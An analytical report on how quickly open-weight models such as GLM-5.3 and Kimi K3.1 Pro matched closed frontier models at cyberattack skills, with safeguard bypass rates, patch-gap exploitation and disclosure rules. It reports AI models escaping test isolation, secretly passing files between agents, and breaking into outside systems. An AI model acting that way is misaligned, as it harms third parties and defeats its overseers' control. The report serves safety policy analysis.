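Better general skill at long computer tasks may explain some of this. On Terminal Bench 3.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, the new model scored 28.3%, up from 4.6%. Z.ai chose the training tasks and could test the model during training, but according to the model card quoted by KIberblick, the cyber abilities still developed faster than expected. That is a problem for anyone who wants to start the warning window with a forecast, as Toner does, and outsiders would have had even less information than Z.ai.

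The model's size offers only limited protection. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, and KIberblick gives a minimum of 217 gigabytes to run it. That is about 2.3 bits per weight, so the figure must refer to a heavily compressed copy. Even that copy would fill three data-centre chips, whereas gpt-oss needs only one of the same kind. But an attacker without such hardware can rent access from a hosting company, and Z.ai's licence does little to control those companies. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), only organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion need a security review before they offer the model as a service.

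Three days after the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with this level of cyber skill would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested that the alarm might be greater than the threat, because Kimi K3 had never managed to run code of its choice in the British and American test. But that was weak reassurance about GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4% on the same benchmark, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3.

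### Tests by governments, a competitor and Epoch AI

In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI found that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Twelve days later, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, in which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, though they accepted that it could also help defenders.

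Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells models that compete with GLM-5.3, which is cheaper. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, GLM-5.3 cost $0.68 per task at its highest setting, while Claude Opus 5 cost $2.34. Anthropic had also justified the restricted release of Mythos Preview by predicting that other developers would soon have similar models, so a similar model from another developer supports that decision.

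The comparison with Claude therefore deserves more caution than the bypass rates, which anyone with the weights can check. The comparison also covers only simple attacks, and experts have found more elaborate ways around closed models' safeguards. The bypass rates matter most for attackers who use GLM-5.3 as published. A skilled group can train the refusals away, so its effective bypass rate was always likely to be close to 100%.

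Anthropic's results on capability are harder to dismiss as self-serving, because they show a cheaper rival almost matching a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview also had 410 attempts, the success rates were 12% and 14%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

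Testers that don't sell rival models also found a large advance. In an evaluation published on 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This agrees with Z.ai's published ExploitBench scores. The security research firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes this as the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, which could make it less reliable for attackers as well as for ordinary users.

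Epoch AI compared GLM-5.3 with closed models on its cyber index, a version of its capability index that combines hacking tests. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found it to be the strongest open-weight model on the index. The scores that Mantell and Stewart (2026) give in the 23 October issue of *The Epoch Brief* show how the lag arises:

| Model | Release in 2026 | Cyber index |
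|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 | Weights on 28 August | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April, restricted | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Later in the year | 171 |

GLM-5.3 scored between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which came out in March and April. The lag of six to seven months makes sense only if Epoch AI counted to 16 October, when it published the comparison. That lag measures how far behind open-weight models were in October. GLM-5.3's weights had been released seven weeks earlier, on 28 August. Counting to that date gives a lag of about four and a half to five and a half months, which is closer to the time defenders had before they faced this model.

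Epoch AI also warns that some scores on the index come from only a few tests. The two-point gap between GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.5 is probably too small to mean much, but the 11-point gap to the strongest closed models is more informative.

None of these assessments could have warned defenders before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. CAISI's came 20 days after the weights, Anthropic's 32 days after and the Japanese institute's 63 days after. The joint test of Kimi K3, by contrast, appeared before the planned publication of that model's weights. To act before GLM-5.3's release, defenders had to rely on Z.ai's own announcement and scores, which gave them two weeks.

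### Firefox fixes turned into attacks

Epoch AI then tested what an attacker could do with GLM-5.3 and public information. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned these fixes into working attacks on six recent Firefox releases for about $1,000 each, without human help. An attacker could have stolen private files from someone who used one of those releases to visit a malicious web page.

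The experiments ran offline, so they put no real users at risk. Epoch AI could not get the same result with Chrome. Bogaart and colleagues think better prompting or a stronger model might change that. They also point out that phone operating systems and router software have a similar delay between when a fix is published and when it is delivered.

This delay (the patch gap) is a short warning window that recurs with every fix. To turn a fix into an attack before users had updated, an attacker used to need a lot of time and expertise, or access to one of the strongest closed models. After 28 August, an attacker needed only a published model and a modest budget. Firefox has more than 200 million users, so a criminal might gain far more than the $1,000 spent.

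Defenders had public warnings of this danger in April. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could turn known flaws into exploits, and Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, predicted that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would probably increase. Software makers had 143 days between Anthropic's announcement and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights to start delivering fixes faster. Epoch AI's October result shows that Firefox still had a gap that attackers could use afterward. Another two months would have helped Firefox users only if the developers had used the time to shorten that gap.

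It is less clear how much attackers have used GLM-5.3. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects AI, argued on 6 October that more than a month after the model's weights came out, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to it. Blanco reports that Lambert sees this as weakening the case for banning open-weight models. Epoch AI noted in June that sceptics had made a similar point about GPT-5.5, whose release had not led to a cyber catastrophe.

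The absence of known attacks is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, because a large wave of break-ins would be visible even if nobody could identify the model used. It is much weaker evidence against smaller attacks. Only 39 days had passed, and Anthropic took about two months to publicly describe the 2025 espionage campaign after detecting it. Anthropic could also watch that campaign on its own service. When attackers use downloaded weights, an investigator may find the malicious code without learning which model wrote it, as Google did with the criminals' zero-day exploit.

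### Kimi K3.1 Pro after Moonshot's filtering

Moonshot responded to the same danger by changing the model. On 23 October it opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to customers on its own service and promised the weights by 4 November, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. It published them on that date. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the model's offensive cyber capabilities amid growing fears about automated hacking. It did so by filtering cyber data out of the training data. Moonshot supported its claim of reduced capabilities with an unpublished in-house test, which outsiders can't repeat.

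Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields, which limited what filtering could achieve. Leaving hacking material out of that extra training could stop the model from learning new techniques, but would not by itself erase the hacking knowledge already in Kimi K3. In the filtering research where protection lasted best, the developers had kept the dangerous text out from the start of training.

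On 8 December, AISI published the first detailed evidence of how capable the filtered model was. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the model did about as well on three new cyber ranges as Mythos 5, which represented the closed frontier of June 2026. It refused none of the tasks. Both models failed to complete AISI's hardest range, which GPT-6 Astra solved.

The new ranges are a better test of danger than AISI's older ones, which had no active defences. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of them, a small company network called "Doing Life" with antivirus software on every machine and weaker login methods disabled. A successful run with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42, less than half of AISI's estimate for one full run of "The Last Ones" with Claude Opus 4.5, though the two ranges differ.

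AISI gave both models the same tools and disconnected them from the internet. It disabled the safeguards on Mythos 5 and used Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offered it through an API. This is close to a fair comparison of capability because Kimi's refusals did not interfere. It may still understate what an attacker could do with Kimi's weights, since an attacker with suitable data could try to train the model in the exploit skills that Moonshot had held back.

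The result suggests that filtering cyber data does not prevent a model from becoming good at attacking networks. To break in, a model has to follow a long plan, use existing tools and recover from mistakes. Programmers need these general skills too, and they are far harder for a developer to remove than hacking examples. Moonshot had trained Kimi K3.1 Pro heavily on long computer tasks, and it reports that the model scores 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which measures such work, compared with 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

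The filtering may still have had an effect, despite AISI's result. Without it, the model might have beaten Mythos 5 or completed the hardest range. AISI's comparison covers attacks on whole networks, so the filtering may also have worked for exploits, the skill Moonshot most wanted to limit. The best check would be to run Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and an unfiltered version on ExploitBench, but only Moonshot could supply the unfiltered version.

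AISI concluded that the gap between closed and open-weight models had broadly held since July, when it estimated four to seven months. Its comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 fits that range whichever end date one uses. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro on its service 136 days (about four and a half months) after Mythos 5's release on 9 June, and anyone could download it 148 days (about five months) after that release. Faisal describes Mythos 5 as a model from six months ago, which is correct if one counts to AISI's December report.

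### How long the Mythos window lasted

The dates are now complete enough to calculate the warning window for what people loosely call Mythos-level hacking. The earliest start in the table below is the day Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview. Anthropic never released that model to everyone, so there are two candidates for general release. GPT-5.5 was the first generally available model that AISI judged comparable, and Claude Fable 5 was the first model of this class that Anthropic sold to the public. All the dates are in 2026, and the windows are in days:

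| Start date | GLM-5.3 on Z.ai's service, 14 August | GLM-5.3's weights, 28 August | Kimi K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's service, 23 October | Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, 4 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First use inside Anthropic, 24 February | 171 | 185 | 241 | 253 |
| Announcement of Mythos Preview, 7 April | 129 | 143 | 199 | 211 |
| General release of GPT-5.5, 23 April | 113 | 127 | 183 | 195 |
| General release of Claude Fable 5, 9 June | 66 | 80 | 136 | 148 |

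The window ranges from a little over two months to more than eight, depending on the dates chosen. Starting it at the release of Fable 5 instead of Anthropic's first internal use shortens it by 105 days. Counting Kimi K3.1 Pro instead of GLM-5.3 as the first equivalent open-weight model adds about 70 days. Using the date a model was first hosted instead of the date its weights were published changes the result by two weeks or less.

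That last choice still matters for defenders, because two weeks is long enough to install an urgent update. But the hosted date is the more cautious end date if the service offers little protection. AISI met no refusals when it used Kimi K3.1 Pro through an interface. If Moonshot's service behaved the same way in October, attackers could have used the model in attacks from the first day, unless Moonshot noticed and banned them.

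The table does not count the release of a safeguarded closed model as an end date. For an attacker who could repeat AISI's six-hour bypass of GPT-5.5, much of the capability was available 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. The longer windows measure how long similar capability took to reach people who could not bypass a closed model's safeguards, or who wanted to work without supervision.

Not every pair of dates refers to the same skill. GPT-5.5 was comparable to the early Mythos Preview on AISI's tests but well behind it on ExploitBench. The row for GPT-5.5 is therefore reasonable for attacks on simulated networks and much less so for browser exploits. The row for Fable 5 has a different problem. Its classifiers kept ordinary customers from using its hacking skill, so its release gave them little new practice in defending themselves. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are also the same underlying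 model, which is stronger than Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 had not caught up with it in every respect by August, as a comparison by test shows:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Closed model | Had GLM-5.3 caught up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% | Yes |
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | Mythos Preview: 57.2% | Nearly |
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% | No |
| Anthropic's exploit attempts | 50 successes | Mythos Preview: 56 successes | Nearly |
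| Epoch AI's cyber index | 160 | Mythos Preview: 165 | Not quite |

Judged by CyberGym alone, the window for finding known flaws had closed within 80 days of the release of Mythos 5, because GLM-5.3 beat the best closed models in Z.ai's comparison. This reading is generous, since the lead was only 0.7 percentage points, Z.ai ran the test itself, and it had trained the model on similar tasks. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 was more than 23 points behind Mythos 5, so how similar the two models appear depends on the test.

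Whether GLM-5.3 has caught up with Mythos Preview depends on how strictly one defines catching up. GLM-5.3 scored slightly lower each time, so under a rule that requires an equal or higher score, it had not caught up by 28 August. Under a rule that allows for measurement error, like the one Epoch AI used for its general index in May, it might have. CAISI measured Mythos Preview's ExploitBench score, while Z.ai reported the score for GLM-5.3. Z.ai's figures for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 match CAISI's exactly, which suggests that the scores are comparable, but a three-point difference could still come from the test set-up.

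The looser rule is safer for planning defenses against exploits. An attacker who gets 50 successes where Mythos Preview would get 56 has nearly the same power, and can buy a few more attempts to make up the difference. By that rule, the public had 143 days of warning about this skill, from Anthropic's announcement to the publication of GLM-5.3's weights. Glasswing's early partners had several weeks more. Anthropic's own staff had 185 days, the first 42 of them before the public knew about the model.

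Downloadable models have taken longer to match Mythos 5 at building exploits. None had done so when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, and Kimi K3.1 Pro may not have either, because Moonshot deliberately held back that skill. AISI's result concerns a different part of an attack, getting through a network once the attacker has a way in. A downloadable model matched Mythos 5 at that skill 148 days after Mythos 5 was released.

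An attacker could use both models, building an exploit with GLM-5.3 and then working through the victim's network with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Lebovic found that two weaker open-weight models did better together than either did alone, but nobody has published a test of this pair. If they work well together, the important end date for a complete attack is 4 November, when the second of them became available to download, even though neither matches the best closed models at everything.

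## Models used only inside the companies that built them

The longest windows for Mythos-level hacking start on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's staff first used Claude Mythos Preview. Outsiders know that date only because Anthropic published it. The date of first internal use is secret for most models, so closed developers may be further ahead than public comparisons show, as Epoch AI and Raschka both acknowledge. The few known dates suggest that companies sometimes use a model only internally for months. How much those months add to anyone's preparation time is a separate question.

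### Internal leads with known dates

An internal lead is the time between a model's first use inside its developer and its release to outsiders:

| Model | First dated sign of it inside the company | Public release | Internal lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Finished training in August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o3 | OpenAI announced test results on 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | At least 3.8 months |
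| OpenAI's olympiad model | OpenAI announced its result on 19 July 2025 | OpenAI expected to wait many months | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | In testing in January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | At least 5 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Staff used it from 24 February 2026 | 9 June 2026, as the stronger Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 months |
| An OpenAI research model | Escaped from a test by early July 2026 | None planned | No end date |
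| OpenAI's next model | On a chart published on 22 November 2026 | None by that date | No end date |

The o3 dates come from Epoch AI's data, which also show how much an internal lead can change a lag. In the May 2026 data, o3 scores 147.3 on the general capability index. The first open-weight model with a higher score is Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot published on 27 January 2026. The lag is a little over nine months if counted from o3's release, but 13 months if counted from OpenAI's announcement of its results. The score belongs to the version released in April 2025, which may have differed from the one OpenAI reported results for in December 2024. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 Thinking was only 1.5 points behind o3 in July 2025, so a rule that allows for measurement error could shorten both lags by six months.

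OpenAI's olympiad model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. GPT-5, which OpenAI released 19 days after announcing that result, was a different model.

An average of these leads would mean little, because each model is in the table for an unusual reason. OpenAI had striking results to announce for o3 and the olympiad model. Claude Opus 4.6 and the OpenAI research model are there because they broke into other organisations' computers during tests. A company that uses an ordinary model for two weeks and then releases it has little reason to publish either date, so the table probably overrepresents long leads. But most entries are minimum leads, and a very strong model that a company kept secret would not appear at all.

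Another approach is to compare the abilities of public and unreleased models on the same date. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) does this with a METR graph that includes unreleased Anthropic models. Two of them differed from public models of the same date by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the trend of 29 points a year. dprkay guesses that the public and unreleased models in each pair came from the same pretrained model, in which case the comparison is little evidence of how far ahead an entirely new model would be.

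### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) includes OpenAI's chart of 22 November 2026, which shows the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. The chart is unusual because it includes a model that outsiders could not use.

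Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Testers show the model the first three words, look up the probability it gave to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. The average over all *N* tokens of a test text is the loss, also called log-perplexity:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct token at position *i*. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 37% would have a loss of 0.99. The same conversion works for the other losses that overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists:

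| Loss | Equivalent probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further transformative capabilities, which OpenAI expects |

Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the 13 models for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They plotted OpenAI's unreleased model but left it out of this calculation. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) describes a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the unreleased model.

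Dividing such a gap by the rate of progress gives a rough estimate of the internal lead, but the estimate depends heavily on which rate is used. A difference of 0.01 in loss equals about three weeks of progress at the new rate and five and a half months at the old one.

The chart places released models at their release dates, so it also can't show how long OpenAI held each one before release. Suppose two models finished training ten months apart, and OpenAI released the first after six months and the second after two. They would appear six months apart on the chart, and progress would look two thirds faster than it was. Shorter waits could explain a little of the acceleration, but not a sevenfold change, which would require the nine months of releases after February to represent more than five years of training.

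gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests a more ordinary cause. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If that is right, OpenAI spent those years ahead in methods that it had not yet combined in a finished model. Even full access to its models would have given outsiders little warning.

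There are also doubts about the measurement. OpenAI used a small set of text from its own codebase, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase calls this unlikely, but mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens.

A bigger limitation for dating dangerous skills is that the loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Someone who saw only OpenAI's loss figures in December 2024 would not have known that o3 was coming.

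The loss can also change when other measures don't. In 2026 it broke from its trend, while capability indexes, including Epoch AI's, did not. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how much models benefit from writing more tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

### The open developer's unreleased months

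People who think the true lead is longer often add the closed developer's hidden months to the public lag. That compares a model one company is still keeping to itself with a model the other company has already published. Open-weight developers also have their models for a while before publishing them, so a fair comparison of the two companies subtracts that time:

lead between companies = public lag + closed model's unreleased period − open-weight model's unreleased period

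The closed developer's true lead is longer than the gap between the public releases only if it waits longer to release its model after building it than the open-weight developer does.

Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 were nearly equal at building exploits, so they make a reasonable example. The public lag was 80 days, counted from the release of Claude Fable 5. Adding the 105 days that Anthropic had the capability before releasing it gives 185 days. Z.ai offered GLM-5.3 on its own service for the last 14 of those days, but has not disclosed when its staff first used the model.

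Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further. It published GLM-5.2 on 16 June, 59 days before it launched GLM-5.3. If the important part of the extra training came after 16 June, Z.ai's staff had the improved model for less than 59 days before the launch.

| Days Z.ai used GLM-5.3 internally before launch (assumed) | Z.ai's whole unreleased period | Anthropic's lead over Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 days | 171 days |
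| 30 | 44 days | 141 days |
| 59 | 73 days | 112 days |

On these assumptions, Anthropic was about four to six months ahead of Z.ai, more than the 80 days between the releases but less than the full 185. Counting from Anthropic's announcement to the publication of GLM-5.3's weights gives 143 days, almost the same as the middle estimate, because the two companies had kept their models secret for about the same length of time before those dates.

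Other open-weight developers have also held models back. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own service for 12 days before publishing the weights. OpenAI was already testing gpt-oss when Moonshot published Kimi K2 on 11 July 2025, so it had the model for at least 25 days before releasing it. Both periods are minimums, as are most of the closed developers' leads.

The subtraction is useful for judging which company is ahead, or when a thief could have stolen the capability from either one. It doesn't apply to a hospital worried about attackers with downloaded models, because the 185 days are the same however long Z.ai had been using GLM-5.3 internally.

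### How withholding a model may slow followers

While a model is used only inside the company that built it, rivals can't distil it, because they have none of its answers to train on. Withholding a model may therefore lengthen the company's lead as well as hide it.

Suppose a follower could match a new closed model on its own nine months after the leader's staff first used it, or four months after it could start collecting the model's answers:

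follower's date = the earlier of 9 months and (*h* + 4) months

where *h* is the number of months the leader keeps the model to itself.

| Months the leader keeps the model inside | Months from first internal use until the follower matches it | Lag measured from public release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 12 | 9 | −3 |

Waiting four months instead of one to release a model delays the follower by three months, but the published lag stays at four months, so lag statistics would not show this benefit. Waiting beyond five months does not slow the follower further, and if the leader waits more than nine, the follower reaches the capability before the leader's release.

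People disagree about how much distillation helps. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Reuters reported in November that, according to an unnamed US official, Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation in talks in July as a standard technique. It is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' answers to build competing models.

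The officials disagree about causes, and the known dates can test only part of that disagreement. The best-documented accusation is that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on the answers of Anthropic's Fable. Because of the June suspension, Fable 5 had been on sale for only about 18 days when Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. Moonshot could have collected a great many answers in that time, but they could have influenced only the last part of Kimi K3's training. If distillation explains much of Kimi K3's ability, most of the answers probably came from older models.

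The Decoder reports that Kratsios, the US science adviser who made that accusation, also accused Moonshot of having access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are subject to US export controls. If both accusations are true, it is hard to tell how much of Kimi K3's progress came from Fable's answers and how much from better hardware.

Kimi K3's weakness at building exploits fits the idea that a follower learns little of what a closed model's classifiers block. GLM-5.3 is evidence that this doesn't hold followers back for long. It came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits only a month after Kimi K3, and Z.ai attributed the model's gains in hacking to Z.ai's own further training. Z.ai may have had some help from a jailbroken closed model, but the general public never had access to Mythos Preview's answers.

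The olympiad model is a similar case. On 27 November 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeekMath-V2 and reported a gold-medal score on the same olympiad's problems. OpenAI had announced its own result 131 days earlier and had not offered that model to the public. DeepSeek ran its test after the solutions were public, so its result is somewhat weaker evidence than OpenAI's. Still, both cases suggest that a capable follower can catch up within about five months without access to the leading model's answers. Knowing that a result is possible may itself help a follower decide which goal to fund.

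### Secrecy and the risks of internal use

A lead gives outsiders time to prepare only if they know about it. In the invented example, a leader that withholds its model for eight months and tells nobody gives the public one month of warning. If it still withholds the model but announces the capability on the first day, the public gets nine months.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", in which defenders can find and fix weaknesses before offensive capabilities become widely available. A company's secret model helps defenders during this window only if the company uses it to fix weaknesses itself or confides in partners.

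Internal use can also cause harm before outsiders know a model exists. In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards when its models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a research model OpenAI did not plan to release was mainly responsible. Agents that were supposed to be separate left files for one another on an internal software service and used the same service to reach the internet. The service failed on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating the activity as a security incident the next day.

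Anthropic took much longer to discover its case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems in January 2026. A partner had built the test and told the model that it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet. Anthropic released the model on 5 February without knowing about the intrusion. Its first search, of about 141,000 test records, missed the case. It found the incident in August, about seven months after it happened, and published it on 9 September.

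These accidents suggest that a closed model can be dangerous to outsiders before its release. But they are poor evidence about deliberate attackers, because the models were doing tests their developers had given them and ran without the usual cyber safeguards.

Theft would be worse than an accident, because someone who stole a secret model's weights could use the model without safeguards before defenders knew that such a capability existed. The public's warning window would then be negative. The longer a company kept the model internal, the more time thieves would have to try to steal it.

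OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before release for a model at the "High" level, and during development for one at the more dangerous "Critical" level, whether or not the company plans to release it. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had paused reinforcement learning on its newest planned release for two weeks. OpenAI thus warned the public about an unfinished model, though it was also responding to an accident.

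### What the public and governments can find out

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes the most direct legal duty to report on internal use. It applies to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework that covers catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of that risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

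The summaries are exempt from public-records requests, so the state can learn of a danger from them but a hospital cannot. They may also come too late. Mythos Preview was in internal use for 42 days before Anthropic announced it, and if a report is due every 91 days, the chance that a due date falls within a given 42-day period is 46%. Theft of a model's weights does not have to be reported as a critical safety incident either, unless it leads to death or injury.

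The European rules depend more on whether a model is sold. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will take more than 10²⁵ operations to train, which can be well before release. The Act's code of practice asks signatories to assess serious risks throughout a model's development and to send the Commission's AI Office a safety report by the time the model goes on the market. But the Act's introductory text excludes a model used only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A research model that its developer never intends to sell could therefore fall outside the rules.

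A computing threshold is also a crude measure of danger. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for models that the Act covers, notes that the company's Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on legal computing thresholds. That is sensible, because o3 improved considerably without a lower pretraining loss. METR's *Notes* include a guide for laboratory staff that also covers laws in New York and Illinois.

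Pre-release testing lets governments examine a model's skills directly. AISI tested an early version of Mythos Preview, and found the universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in time for OpenAI to change the safeguards before release. Such tests can warn the government about a capability before the model is released, and warn the public too if the testers publish quickly. However, tests tied to a release would miss a model like the one that broke into Hugging Face, which OpenAI had no plans to release.

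Companies have also let independent reviewers see some of their internal evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, covers an unreleased model identified only as "Model 2" and describes a review conducted before staff begin using a model. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version of the report for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low. They gave the models' limited capabilities as the main reason, ahead of Anthropic's safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If limited capability keeps the risk low, the assessment may not hold for the next internal model.

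Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted that review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed only minor points after hearing from the company. Jurkovic and colleagues had seen only the internal report, without the evidence behind it. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. The public learned this 113 days after 15 July. Open-weight models are about four to seven months behind in hacking, so a similar delay in disclosing a cyber capability would use up at least half of the warning time.

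Reviewers can try to avoid this delay by forecasting. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, it used the trend in the length of tasks models could complete to forecast the next six months. It found that further development in that period, including of internal models that did not exist yet, would pose low risk if the trend held. METR relied partly on OpenAI's own statements, and warned that an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing could break the trend. OpenAI's pretraining loss started falling much faster within those six months, though that is a different measure from the one METR had extrapolated.

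OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, adds a checkpoint when an internal lead begins. It divides a model's life into research, staff use and public release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Staff use greatly increases risk because the model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. According to 日本時事新聞, before staff use OpenAI tests whether the model gets around safety restrictions and how well staff can monitor it. It also adds the same classifiers against cyber and biological misuse that it applies to public users.

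OpenAI's review is internal and overseen by a board committee, and a rule that staff must wait for it does not by itself inform anyone else. If OpenAI published the date and main findings of each review, outsiders would know when a capability came into use inside the company. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further in one respect, arguing that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would create evidence even earlier, but it too would help outside defenders only if someone shared it.

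Two plans from November 2026 could make more of this evidence public. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company in a secure environment, with agreed procedures for disputes and publication. Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits on pretraining loss and not pass each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Publishing the loss figures would reveal that a stronger model was coming without releasing outputs that others could train on, though Pachocki accepts that it would also show competitors where OpenAI stands.

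Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He values the measure for research but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. One, described by Lorica, is that developers who could not lower their loss would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. A more immediate problem for defenders is that they can infer from a falling loss that some internal model has become better at prediction, but not whether it can now build exploits or help make a pathogen.
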